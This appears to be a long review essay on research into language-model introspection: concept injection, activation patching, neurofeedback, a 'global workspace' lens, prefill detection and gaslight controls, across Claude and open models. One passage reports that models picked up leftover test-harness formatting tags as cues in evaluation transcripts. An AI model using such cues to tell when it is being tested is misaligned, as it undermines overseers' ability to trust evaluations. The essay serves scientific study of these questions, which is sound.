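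Deliberate control is a stronger claim than any of these explanations. It would require the model to track how strongly it represents the word and correct the strength if it is too high or too low, which tagging does not. Researchers could test for this by removing the aquariums component from the first half of the reply. If the model monitors itself, it should represent the word more strongly than usual in the second half. If it only uses tagging, the representation should be as strong as usual, or slightly weaker because fewer earlier tokens contain the word.

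Activation patching could test tagging. Researchers would use two prompts of equal length, such as "Always think about aquariums" and "Never think about aquariums", so that token positions match. During the "never" run, they would replace only the keys of the instruction's tokens with those from the "always" run. If the word then became nearly as strong on the reply tokens as in the "always" run, the instruction would be acting mainly through the keys. Patching only the reply tokens' queries would test whether those tokens search for the word differently, and patching only the values would test whether the instruction makes the model store the word more strongly. If the effect is plain priming, none of these changes should matter much. To test for preparation, researchers could also check whether patching raises the logit of "aquariums".

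### Neurofeedback and the problem of choosing one's words

Other researchers have studied whether a model can control its activations without being given a concept to think about. In neurofeedback, people see a live reading of a signal from their own brain and learn to raise or lower it. Ji-An and colleagues adapted this technique to language models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025). They chose a direction in a model's activations and labelled example sentences by where the model's activations fell along it. After seeing these examples, the model had to predict the label of a new sentence or, in other trials, shift its own activations toward a given label. It could do both to some extent without any change to its weights, and did better with some directions than others.

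Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model could infer the labels from the sentences alone. The examples describe actions, some of them morally wrong, such as telling a baby "I hated her". If the chosen direction separates right from wrong, the model only has to associate one label with bad behaviour.

They tested this by shuffling the moral labels before using them to find a direction. The new direction is still a real property of the model's activations, but it is unrelated to morality. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. A larger Llama and a Qwen model gave similar results.

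Ji-An and colleagues had also used principal component analysis to find the directions along which activations vary most. For these directions, Singh and colleagues trained linear classifiers that saw only the averaged input embeddings, the vectors for the words before any layer has processed them. The classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. Every activation can in principle be predicted from the input, because the model computes it from the input, but this test showed that a simple linear rule was enough.

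They found the same problem in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who gave a model evidence against a fact it knew, such as a text implying that Rome is the capital of France, and measured the relative strength of the two beliefs inside the model. The model then had to predict which of three levels this measure fell into. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were right on 42 to 54 percent of examples, depending on the setting. Classifiers given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", were right on 48 to 57 percent. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also intervened on the models' internal beliefs and report that the predictions shifted. That is better evidence that the predictions depend on internal states, although an intervention can change an answer without the model monitoring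 those states.

These results show that a model can succeed at such tasks without access to its activations, but they don't show that it lacks access. The activations may hardly vary along a direction fitted to random labels. A model with access to only some directions would fail on it, as would a model with no access.

The same problem affects the experiments on control. A model told to raise a score that tracks wrongdoing can write about something shocking, which shifts its activations and raises the score. Singh and colleagues point out that this is ordinary control over text, which nobody doubts. Lindsey adds that replacing the model's reply with fixed text doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model may still have intended to write something related to the examples.

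His own experiment avoids the first problem because the model writes the same sentence under both instructions. It still has the second problem, since a model told to think about aquariums may prepare to write about them. He tried to reduce this by telling the model not to write anything besides that sentence.

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 use stricter designs. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) requires privileged access, meaning that the model should be able to control the signal only by using information from its own activations. Across four open models and three datasets, control was statistically significant in only some settings. The paper concludes that superficial mechanisms could still explain the earlier positive results.

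*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) uses a conversation in which the model sees each sentence's score before the next sentence. A model could raise the score by working out from earlier scores which sentences do well, by consulting its activations to choose a sentence, or by changing how it processes a sentence that someone else wrote. If a different model writes the sentences, the tested model can't be choosing them, but the writer could still learn from the scores, so a rising score doesn't prove that the tested model controls its processing.

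Lindsey's experiment directly tests whether an instruction changes how a model processes fixed text, and the instruction seems to do so. The experiment doesn't show that the model uses information about its own activations to make this change.

### A workspace of words the model could say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, repeat the instruction test with a different method of reading activations. This is not an independent replication, because Lindsey also supervised this work and it also uses Claude models.

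Their method, the Jacobian lens, is a refinement of the logit lens. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the residual stream would affect the end of the model, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the result over a thousand texts, which gave a matrix *J*. They then read a stream *h* as

lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* · norm(*Jh*))

*U* is the matrix that turns the final stream into token scores, and norm is the usual rescaling before that step. The formula gives a ranked list of words that the current state makes the model more likely to output, now or later. The logit lens is the same formula without *J*.

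In the middle layers, about 25 of these words are typically active at a time. Together they account for less than 10 percent of the variation in the activations, but they matter a great deal for some tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

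Other tasks don't depend on these directions. When the model read a passage in Spanish, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer about which language it was reading, but when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers compare the active words to the contents of a global workspace, which in one theory of consciousness is a small store of information that many processes in the brain can use. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the active words to the thoughts that people can describe and control. The researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences.

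The workspace also affects reports of injected thoughts. Gurnee and colleagues prefilled Sonnet 4.5's reply with a claim to have detected a thought. Without an injection, the model's most likely next word was "elephant", which the lens had already shown while the model was processing the question. Default guesses like this one and Qwen's "apple" may therefore come from words that are already active before the reply begins.

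They then split concept vectors made by Lindsey's method into a workspace part and the rest. The workspace part typically accounts for only 6 to 7 percent of a vector's variance. Injecting it into the user's message made the model name the concept nearly as often as injecting a pure lens direction did. Injecting the rest of the vector rarely did so, even at several times the strength. Because of the prefill, this tests only whether the model can name the concept. The result suggests that most of a concept vector doesn't affect what the model can name, and that Lindsey's cosine similarity may largely measure parts of the representation that the model can't easily report.

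### Thinking of oranges while writing about a painting

To test instructed thinking, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" across a range of layers, and sometimes "lemon". In the last few layers, it showed the end of "crookedly" instead. This resembles the return to baseline that Lindsey found in Opus 4.1.

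The experiment compared an instruction to think about a subject with an instruction to ignore it and with no instruction. A trial counted as a detection if the target word ranked first at any layer and any token of the reply. The word was almost never detected without an instruction. It was detected on a substantial share of trials under "think", which tended to be higher in larger models, and on fewer trials under "ignore". This criterion is lenient, but the near-zero rate without an instruction shows that it rarely produced false positives.

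The trend with model size doesn't necessarily conflict with Lindsey's finding that older, less capable models had a larger gap. He measured the average difference in strength between two instructions, while Gurnee and colleagues measured how often a word reached the top of a list.

Copying a word from the prompt doesn't easily explain some of the results. For example, "orange" isn't in the instruction about citrus fruits. Another instruction was to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. On the same token, the lens showed "arithmetic" at earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". If a tag makes heads attend more to the instruction, they could copy the numbers in the problem, but something else must do the calculation.

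The model could do that calculation on the prompt tokens, before it copies the sentence. Later layers would hold later steps, and the attention heads in each layer could copy the step held there to the reply. The lens would then show the steps in the same order on the reply. Blocking the reply's attention to the prompt after the layers where "nine" appears would help to tell these possibilities apart. If "seven" still appeared, the model would be finishing the calculation on the reply token.

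The lens also showed words such as "thinking", "imagine" and "focused", usually at earlier layers than the subject of the thought. Gurnee and colleagues interpret them as a representation of the act of imagining. If they are right, the model not only tags a word but also represents what it is doing. But an instruction to concentrate or think makes such words likely through priming, and the experiment doesn't show that the model uses them to control anything.

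The researchers also looked for attention heads that relay the active words from one token to another. They used the heads' weights to identify these "broadcast heads", choosing the 1 percent of middle-layer heads that copied lens directions most strongly and faithfully. When they removed these heads' output, the model's rate of naming injected concepts fell from 54 to 9 percent. Removing the output of the same number of random heads from the same layers did not reduce the rate.

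These heads are good candidates for carrying "aquariums" to the reply, but the researchers chose them for what they copy, and tagging concerns where heads read. Gurnee and colleagues have not identified what brings a representation into the workspace, though they suspect something like selection by attention. Ji-An and colleagues studied only the residual stream and left attention heads to future work. None of these experiments tests tagging directly.

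### Trying not to think of a white bear

People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of it more often than people given no instruction. Gurnee and colleagues see a parallel in their results, because the target word appeared more often with an "ignore" instruction than with no instruction.

The parallel is weaker than it sounds, because an instruction to ignore a concept has to mention it. The researchers found that a mention alone can activate a concept almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. "Ignore" produced much less activation than "focus", so it probably reduces the effect of the mention rather than causing a rebound. In a rebound, the concept would be more active after "ignore" than after a neutral mention.

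If a bare mention of a word is nearly as effective as an instruction to think about it, most of the gap between the "think" and "ignore" instructions comes from the instruction to ignore. Tagging would then work mainly by reducing activation rather than increasing it. The wording also matters, because "Don't think about X" reduced activation less than the "ignore" phrasings did.

Gurnee and colleagues also told a post-trained model and its base model to think, or not to think, about one of 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying a sentence. Both models copied the sentence perfectly, and in both the concept was among the top five words somewhere in the reply on nearly every trial, under either instruction. The base model failed to keep the concept out when told not to think about it, which suggests that this failure doesn't depend on post-training. But the measure was close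 to its maximum under both instructions, so it could hardly reveal a difference in strength.

Under "don't think", the lens also showed a word beginning with "fail" on 93 percent of trials and "damn" on 82 percent in the post-trained model, compared with 17 and 30 percent in the base model. These words did not appear in either model under "think". Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret these words as a trace of the model noticing that it has failed to suppress the thought.

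If that is right, it is evidence for monitoring, which tagging doesn't require. But the instruction itself could also prompt the words. People often write about failing to suppress a thought, so a model that has read "don't think about" may produce these words whether or not it has failed. The researchers acknowledge they have not shown that the failure causes them. They could test this by removing the concept's direction from the reply while leaving the instruction in place. If "damn" disappeared along with the bridge, the model would be responding to its own state. If it stayed, the instruction alone would be enough to produce it.

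## Telling thoughts from text and disowning prefilled words

A model that copies a sentence while thinking about an unrelated concept, such as aquariums, represents both on the same tokens. Lindsey also tested whether a model can report a concept and a text separately. He injected a concept on the tokens of a sentence and asked the model either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. In another experiment, he prefilled a word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Attention heads that models use for ordinary tasks in other contexts could explain both results.

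### Naming the concept and copying the sentence

Concept vectors come from activations on text that mentions the concept, so a bread vector might make the model act as if it had read the word "bread". To check this, Lindsey made 50 random pairs, each with a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and an unrelated word. He added the word's vector only on the sentence's tokens. In one run the prompt was "Tell me what word you think about when you read the line below", and in another it was "Repeat the line below". Both prompts included "Answer immediately."

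Claude Sonnet 4 scored the first answer by picking the word most closely related to it from a list of ten, which contained the injected word and nine random ones. Random guessing would pick the injected word 10 percent of the time. The copy counted only if the whole sentence appeared in the reply, ignoring capitalization. A pair was a success if the tested model passed both tests.

Every Claude model tested did well above chance at its best layer and strength, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Choosing from ten words is a lenient test, since a model that detected only something like "oven" would probably still pick "bread". The Opus models did much worse when the prompt didn't include "Answer immediately", so Lindsey treats the result as proof that the ability exists and makes no claim about how general it is.

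His explanation is that the model uses different attention heads for the two instructions, possibly in different layers. An injection changes only what later layers read, so heads in earlier layers can still copy the original sentence, while heads in later layers read the altered stream and can retrieve the concept.

The heads could also be in the same layer and read different subspaces, or parts, of the stream. If *W* is the matrix that a head uses to compute values, then (leaving aside normalisation) it copies

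*W*(*h* + α*v*) = *Wh* + α*Wv*

When the concept vector *v* lies outside the subspace that the head reads, *Wv* is close to zero and the head copies what it would have copied without *v*. Another head, with a different *W*, may copy mostly the concept.

Other research supports this kind of division. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes separate heads for copying text token by token and for carrying the meanings of words. The meaning heads output language-independent representations, which the model uses to translate. Without the copying heads, models paraphrase text instead of repeating it exactly. A bread vector could therefore disturb the model's representation of a sentence's meaning while leaving the exact wording intact.

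Lindsey finds this selection among heads unremarkable. Many tasks require models to select between mechanisms, such as those for translating a sentence or copying it. Researchers already knew that middle and late layers represent more abstract things than the words of the input. He does find it interesting that an instruction mentioning the model's "thoughts" can direct it to the right heads. He suggests that models may have learned this by predicting text in which characters sometimes report what they are thinking.

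The result still counts against the idea that an injected concept is just hallucinated text, because the model can leave the concept out when it copies the sentence. It doesn't show that the model noticed anything unusual, because an impulse to say the word is enough to produce the right answer. Lindsey makes this point about a similar test, in which he injected a concept and asked "What are you thinking about?"

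A simple control would be to ask for "a word" after the sentence without mentioning thoughts. If the model said "bread" just as often, the reference to thinking would not be affecting the answer. A second control would put the instruction after the sentence. In the original prompts the instruction comes first, so it can change how the model processes the sentence as well as which heads read it later. With the instruction at the end, the stored keys and values for the sentence would be identical in both runs, so any difference would have to come from how the model reads them.

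### Accepting a word as intended

The prefill experiment starts with the same request for a word, but Lindsey wrote the reply himself, using a random word. He then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model typically said it was an accident. When he reran the conversation with the word's vector added on the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled reply, the model more often said it had meant the word, and it made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In an example with "bread", Opus 4.1 began to justify its choice, recognised that the justification was bizarre and backed away from it. Lindsey counted such replies as accepting the word.

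Without an injection, the model can disown the word without introspecting, because anyone reading the conversation could see that "bread" is an odd response to a sentence about a painting, and the wording of the question suggests a mistake. Only the change in the model's answer under injection is evidence about its internal states. Every condition used a prefilled word, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the model would disown a word it had chosen itself.

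Lindsey tested 50 sentence-word pairs and used two main controls. In the first, he injected a different concept over the sentence. The model disowned the word less often with the matching concept than with the different one, so an arbitrary disturbance isn't enough. In the second, he injected the matching concept after the prefill, on the line that asks whether the word was an accident. This had no similar effect, so having the concept active while the model answers isn't enough either. He also checked that the model could still copy the sentence under injection. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, and many other Claude models showed it to a smaller degree.

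### Recomputing or remembering

The model has to estimate how likely it was to say the word. It could work this out from the text alone, or it could consult its earlier prediction. Just before the reply begins, the model predicts the next word, and the keys and values at that position remain available to later tokens.

The injection separates these two explanations because the text is the same with and without it. A judgment based only on the text should not change, but the model's judgment does, which means that the model uses something it computed earlier. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found related evidence in an open model, which reported injections that they had removed before asking about them.

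It is much less certain that the model remembers an *intention*. A transformer's attention heads read stored keys and values rather than raw text, and the injection altered these on the sentence's tokens. The model may now represent the sentence about a painting as related to bread. If it then computed afresh which word fits the sentence, "bread" would seem to fit, even with no record of what the model had been about to say. The copying control doesn't exclude this, because a model can reproduce the words of a sentence even when its representation of the meaning has shifted.

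| Vector added | Predicted from text alone | Predicted from a stored intention | Predicted from an altered sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Disowns | Disowns | Disowns | Mostly disowns |
| Matching word, before prefill | Disowns | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts more often |
| Another word, before prefill | Disowns | Disowns | Disowns | Accepts less often than with the matching word |
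| Matching word, after prefill | Disowns | Disowns | Disowns | No similar effect |

The last two explanations make the same predictions throughout. Lindsey acknowledges that the model could use anything on the spectrum between raw text and a finished intention. Activation patching could narrow this down. Researchers would leave the sentence clean and patch in keys and values from an injected run only at the token just before the prefilled word, where the model predicts its reply. If the model then accepted "bread", it would be relying on the prediction. If it accepted the word only when the sentence's own tokens carried the injection, the sentence's altered meaning would be the better explanation.

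### Concordance heads

Lindsey proposes "concordance heads" as a possible mechanism for this check. The term comes from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers questions such as whether a banana is yellow. Concordance heads attend more strongly when two things match, and discordance heads attend more strongly when they don't. With "yellow" on the query side and "banana" on the key side, the concordance heads' score goes up. Replacing "yellow" with "red" lowers that score and raises the discordance heads' score.

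Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening "yellow" and adding "red" in the queries of these heads. The model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No", although the word in the text was still "yellow". Scaling the output of a single head could also reverse the answer. The same heads seemed to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

In the prefill experiment, the query would represent the word in the reply and the key would represent the word the model had predicted:

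score = *q*(word produced) · *k*(word predicted) / √*d*

Injecting "bread" over the sentence would shift the prediction, and therefore the key, towards "bread". This would raise the score for a prefilled "bread", and the model would treat the word as its own. Injecting "trumpets" would shift the key in a direction that wouldn't raise the score, and an injection after the prefill would be too late to change the key. One head of this kind could therefore explain the results of both controls.

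However, the original finding also gives less reason to assume a stored intention. Kamath and colleagues found that the heads matched "yellow" directly with "banana". They had expected the model to work out "yellow" first and then compare it with the stated colour, but found no clear evidence that it did. A head could likewise match "bread" directly with the altered sentence, without the model looking up its earlier prediction. Nobody has yet shown that concordance heads are involved in judging prefilled words.

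### Later tests of prefill detection

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for the comparison inside Llama 3.1 70B, using pairs of prompts such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". They told the model there was a 50 percent chance that someone had written the beginning of its reply, and asked it to judge at the end whether this had happened.

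The researchers then swapped the stored keys and values of the user's message between the two prompts. When the model had freely chosen a food, swapping in the haggis request could make it report a prefill that had never happened. This worked in all eight subject areas for at least one choice of when to start the swap, but in only five when the swap began with the first token of the reply. In the opposite test, they followed the open request with the prefill "Haggis is", which the model normally flagged, and then swapped in the haggis request. In the five areas they tested, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

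The swap worked even when it began after the model had finished its answer, so the model must make the comparison when it judges the answer, rather than flag an odd word while reading it and recall the flag later. The swap also leaves the answer's wording unchanged, so a difference in style can't explain the new verdict. Yet in one example without a swap, the model justified a correct verdict by calling its opening more poetic than usual, which suggests that its stated reasons may have little to do with how it reaches a verdict.

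G. and Lindsey interpret the model as reading a stored intention from the user's message. But in the haggis prompt, the user asks for haggis. After the swap, the model may simply be detecting that its reply about another food doesn't answer the request, or that "Haggis is" now does. The original experiment has the same ambiguity, because the injection may have changed the apparent meaning of the sentence. The study extends the effect to an open model, but Lindsey co-wrote it, so it isn't an independent replication.

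It also rules out one simple mechanism for the verdict, an internal measure of how surprising the last token was. This measure contributes to models being more certain about the next token when they continue their own text than when they continue another model's. When G. and Lindsey applied only the part of the swap's effect that lies in the directions representing surprise and uncertainty, the verdict stayed the same. Applying the rest reproduced the full change in the verdict. This model therefore seems to use different signals to recognise a prefill in its verdict and to become less certain in response to one.

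In newer models, cues in the text matter a great deal. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that contradicted a model's stable preferences, such as a preference for indie games over blockbusters. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9 to 35 percent of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned its own text. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether a model called the text foreign, while a conflict with its preferences mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer, which Opus 4.5 often did without reporting anything wrong.

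Some cues were unrelated to authorship, such as the hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in GPT-5.2's messages in longer transcripts. Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a clue, and removing them changed its answers substantially. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost all the coding transcripts it saw, including most of its own successful ones. Wang and colleagues' results show that a model can recognise a prefill from evidence available to any reader. Recognition of this kind would fail Lindsey's requirement that the path from state to report stay inside the model. Because the study measured only behaviour, it doesn't show whether any model used an earlier prediction.

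### Different best layers

In Opus 4.1, the prefill effect was strongest with injections slightly over halfway through the layers. The model was best at detecting an injected thought, and at telling it apart from text, when the injection was about two thirds of the way through. Injections there did not affect whether it accepted a prefilled word. Lindsey infers that the model uses different mechanisms for different tasks rather than one general faculty.

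The inference is plausible but indirect. An injection only has to come early enough for the relevant components to read the vector, so the best layer for it doesn't show where the mechanism is. For the model to name the concept, attention must carry it from the sentence to the reply. Accepting a prefilled word by consulting a prediction takes two steps. Attention must first carry the concept from the sentence to the token where the model predicts its reply, and later heads must then read it from there. This longer route needs more layers, so the injection would have to come earlier even if both tasks used the same heads.

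The failure two thirds of the way through the model is more informative than the difference between the peaks. The naming and prefill experiments used the same sentences and vectors, so a weak vector at that layer can't explain the failure. Evidently, a concept that the model can name doesn't always make it accept a word as intended.

The other two tasks peak at the same layer, but this is weak evidence that they share a mechanism, because Lindsey's score for injected thoughts depends on naming the concept as well as detecting the injection. Scoring both together could make the peaks coincide even if detection alone worked best at a different layer from naming, as it did in Gemma 3 27B.

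Removing attention heads would test the inference more directly. If removing one group stopped Claude from accepting prefilled words but left naming intact, and removing another group did the reverse, the two tasks would depend on separate components. The closest existing evidence is G. and Lindsey's finding that verdicts about prefills don't depend on the surprise signal. They intervened on the signals themselves, but their result separates two ways of responding to a prefill in Llama and doesn't compare detecting prefills with detecting injected thoughts.

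## Whether anomaly detection counts as introspection

If a model reports an injected thought because some of its components respond to abnormal activations, its report is true and depends on its internal state. Researchers disagree about whether that makes it introspective. Singh and colleagues argue that a model can pass the injection test by reacting to a state without monitoring it. Their argument runs as follows:

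1. Introspection in the strong sense requires privileged access to one's own states and a second-order process that monitors them.
2. A model that detects injections has privileged access.
3. An alarm with no second-order process could produce the same reports.
4. The reports therefore don't establish that the model introspects in the strong sense.

The words "in the strong sense" matter because philosophers disagree about what introspection is. Some think it is an inner sense, a mechanism separate from the rest of thinking that represents one's own mental states. Others think that people learn about their own minds indirectly, for example by interpreting themselves the way they interpret other people. Singh and colleagues object only to the claim that models have an inner sense. They consider the indirect kind fairly easy for a model to achieve.

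### What privileged access requires

A model has privileged access to a fact if its activations contain information about it that nobody could get from the text alone. If *t* is the text, *h* the activations and *y* the correct answer, Singh and colleagues require that

I(*t*; *y*) is low and I(*h*; *y*) is high

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. This condition is hard to meet in an ordinary run. The model computes *h* from the text, so *h* can't reveal anything about the text that the text doesn't contain. It can only reveal how this particular model processes the text. Tests in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations mostly failed the condition, because simple classifiers could predict the labels from the input words.

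Injection meets the condition by design. The experimenter decides at random whether to inject and leaves the text unchanged, so the model can't infer the answer from the text. If half the trials have an injection, the correct answer contains one bit of information. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of injected trials and never claimed a detection on clean ones, so its answers provided only about 0.11 bits each.

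Privileged access alone is weak evidence of introspection. Researchers have trained models to describe their own activations and found that a model explains its own internals better than other models can. Singh and colleagues point out that training optimises each model to work with its own activations, so it would have this advantage even without introspection.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes two other results. In one, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it predicted that behaviour better than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. But the first model might work out what it would do without inspecting its activations. In the other, models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and their judgments matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.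 The survey calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed.

### A rule that reports altered activations

A language model does all its work on its activations. When it labels a film review as positive, it derives the label from an internal representation of the review, and nobody calls that introspection. Singh and colleagues see no reason to treat the label "injected" differently just because outsiders can't see the activations it depends on.

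The same point applies to a much simpler system, such as a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm of the activations, which is their length as a vector, passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20 percent above the usual length. If the injected vector α*v* is perpendicular to *h*, the new length is

|*h* + α*v*| = √(|*h*|² + |α*v*|²)

An injected vector with the same length as *h* makes the total about 41 percent longer than usual, so the rule prints its message. Few people would say that the rule introspects, even though the message is true, depends on the activations, and could not be produced reliably from the text.

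Models probably don't use this exact rule, because they often miss random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors they detect. But the example only needs to show that a system can report tampering correctly without introspecting. A rule that measured length along certain directions would be an equally good example.

Singh and colleagues define a second-order process as one whose input is a representation of another computation in the same system. On its own, this definition also seems too broad. The rule in the example takes as input the length of a vector that another computation produced, so it seems to qualify, as does every layer of a transformer after the first. Excluding them requires Singh and colleagues' further condition that a second-order process be distinct from the ordinary processing it monitors. A dedicated anomaly circuit might meet that condition. The circuit in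 Gemma 3 27B probably doesn't, since it seems to consist largely of ordinary features, such as those for geology, interjections and the word "no".

### The gaslight test

In Lindsey's experiment, the model only has to tell injected runs from normal ones, so it could succeed by detecting any irregularity. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", which leaves the activations alone and pushes the model towards a concept through prompt statements such as "You are obsessed with X." A model that is specifically sensitive to tampering with its activations should be able to distinguish these trials from injections.

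They tested four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 3 27B. On injected trials, they added the vector to the last line of the prompt, "Trial 1: What do you detect?" For Gemma, they also added it to the reply. They searched a range of layers and strengths and reported the settings at which each model detected injections best.

In the two-way version, the prompt told the model that the experimenter would either inject a thought or do nothing. The table shows how often three of the models reported an injection.

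| Model | Normal trials | Injected trials | Gaslight trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Llama 3.1 70B rarely reported an injection on normal trials and detected injections more often than Claude had, but it also reported injections on gaslight trials. Gemma's results varied widely between concepts, with a standard deviation of 24.2 percentage points, so a few concepts probably account for most of its detections.

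Gemma reported an injected thought more than four times as often after a suggestion in the prompt as after a real injection. However, the two-way version offers no correct answer on gaslight trials. Someone told that she is obsessed with bread might reasonably say that a thought about bread has been put into her mind, especially if the only other answer is that nothing happened.

The three-way version solves this problem by explicitly naming manipulation of the prompt as a third possibility. The models still couldn't reliably tell the two interventions apart. Llama 3.1 70B was close to chance and favoured "injection", while Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Qwen occasionally reported one intervention or the other, at rates of up to 7.7 percent, but did not distinguish between them. Llama 3.1 8B gave these answers:

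| Actual trial | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50.8% | 17.2% | 20.4% | 11.6% |
| Injected | 36.5% | 28.9% | 30.0% | 4.7% |
| Gaslight | 31.2% | 30.9% | 37.1% | 0.8% |

Llama had some ability to detect that a trial was unusual but almost none to identify what had been done. It reported some kind of intervention on 37.6 percent of normal trials, 58.9 percent of injected trials and 68.0 percent of gaslight trials. But when it reported one, it chose "injection" about equally often on injected trials (49 percent) and gaslight trials (45 percent).

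The results also depended on the wording of the prompt. The researchers tried a conversational and an instruction-style prompt for each version, and based their main results on whichever one reproduced Lindsey's finding in the two-way test.

### What the confusion shows

Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may respond to irregularity in general rather than specifically to changes in their activations. They regard distinguishing injections from prompts as a minimal requirement for second-order processing. This is debatable because introspection is about the model's state, and injected and gaslight trials differ in what caused that state. A gaslight prompt telling a model that it is obsessed with bread probably strengthens its representation of bread. If the model then reports an injected thought about bread, it may have correctly identified what it is representing but mistaken the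 source.

People make similar mistakes. A woman may know a tune is stuck in her head without knowing whether she heard it that morning or just remembered it. Psychologists use the term "source monitoring" for the ability to work out where a memory or thought came from. People who fail at it can still have access to the thought.

The gaslight trials also test reading comprehension. The suggestion is explicit in the prompt, so a model could identify these trials without any access to its activations. Llama 3.1 8B identified them only 37.1 percent of the time. A model that doesn't recognise an explicit suggestion in its prompt may not have understood the three options, in which case its confusion about injections would be weak evidence of what it can detect internally.

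The choice of layers may also have made the task harder. The best settings for the two Llama models and Qwen used injections at layer 2 or 4, so almost the whole model processed the altered activations, much as it would process unusual words. Injections in later layers might be easier to tell from text, although the researchers' search favoured early ones. Gemma's detection rate was far below the 38 percent that Macar and colleagues obtained by injecting at layer 37, a layer this search did not include.

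In other experiments, models rarely or never mistook a stray word in the text for an injection, which suggests that they don't treat all irregularities alike. But a stray word is a much weaker cue than a statement that the model is obsessed with something, so these results don't contradict the gaslight test.

The gaslight test is therefore fairly good evidence that a "yes" from these models doesn't specifically indicate altered activations. It is much weaker evidence that the models lack access to their own states. It also doesn't cover Claude, which Singh and colleagues could not test because Lindsey's experiment requires access to the model's activations. They expect developers could train models to distinguish the two interventions, but training might create a new classifier rather than bring out an existing ability.

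### Registering a state and representing it

Lindsey argues that a model can't answer "yes" without first registering internally that something is unusual. But the threshold rule also has an intermediate step, comparing the norm with the threshold. The disagreement is about whether such a step represents the model's state or merely varies with it.

If the intermediate signal only weakens a model's default "No", there is little reason to call it a representation of a thought. The reading in a smoke detector also varies with the smoke, but it only sets off the siren. The case would be stronger if the model could also use the signal to judge how far to trust its other answers, or to compare its present state with an earlier one. In Gemma, the most promising candidate for such a signal is the sign of surprise that appears by layer 45, though this may only reflect the wording of the upcoming reply.

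Lindsey's claims are more modest than the phrase "introspective awareness" suggests. He treats this awareness as a matter of degree, and a model may have it only for some states and in some contexts. His definition doesn't require any particular mechanism. He also notes that a model could introspect without reporting it, as people who can't speak or write presumably do, and that these abilities may not have the philosophical significance they have in humans.

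*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* treats anomaly detection and introspection as compatible. It counts detecting an internal change as introspective access if the report is grounded, stays internal and does not directly translate the change into an answer. Its evidence on the last condition is that injected router outputs did not restore most of the missing reports while the gate heads stayed at their clean outputs, so information about the location is not enough to produce a report.

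This is evidence against a direct translation, but it doesn't rule out a mechanism like a burglar alarm, which can have one circuit that determines whether it rings and another that shows which door has opened. The two circuits can do these separate jobs without either one representing the system's own state as such.

Macar and colleagues are also cautious about whether their results show introspection or a simulation of it. Singh and colleagues credit them with first steps towards the mechanistic evidence needed to answer the question. Singh and colleagues also think the effect of the fixed bias vector suggests that Gemma's reports depend heavily on how readily post-training lets it answer "yes". They think the experiments still don't determine whether the signal behind those reports is first-order or second-order.

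Simulated and genuine introspection may not be sharply distinct. A model could be imitating a person who looks inward, but if its "yes" depends on its activations, its answer still provides information about them. The details it adds are much less trustworthy. When Claude described the injected "all caps" vector as "overly intense", Lindsey could verify that Claude had detected and identified the vector, but not that it had any basis for that description.

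### Causal bypassing

A report can be true even though the state it describes played no part in producing it. Suppose developers fine-tune a model to make risky choices, and it then describes itself as a risk-taker. It may have consulted its new preference, or the training may have taught it the risky behaviour and the self-description separately:

- consulting the state: training → preference for risk → self-description
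- bypassing the state: training → self-description

Morris and Plunkett call the second route causal bypassing. Showing that the report changes when the state is changed doesn't rule it out, because the intervention may cause both changes directly. Tests that ask a model to name an injected concept are especially vulnerable to this problem, since steering alone can make the model produce the word.

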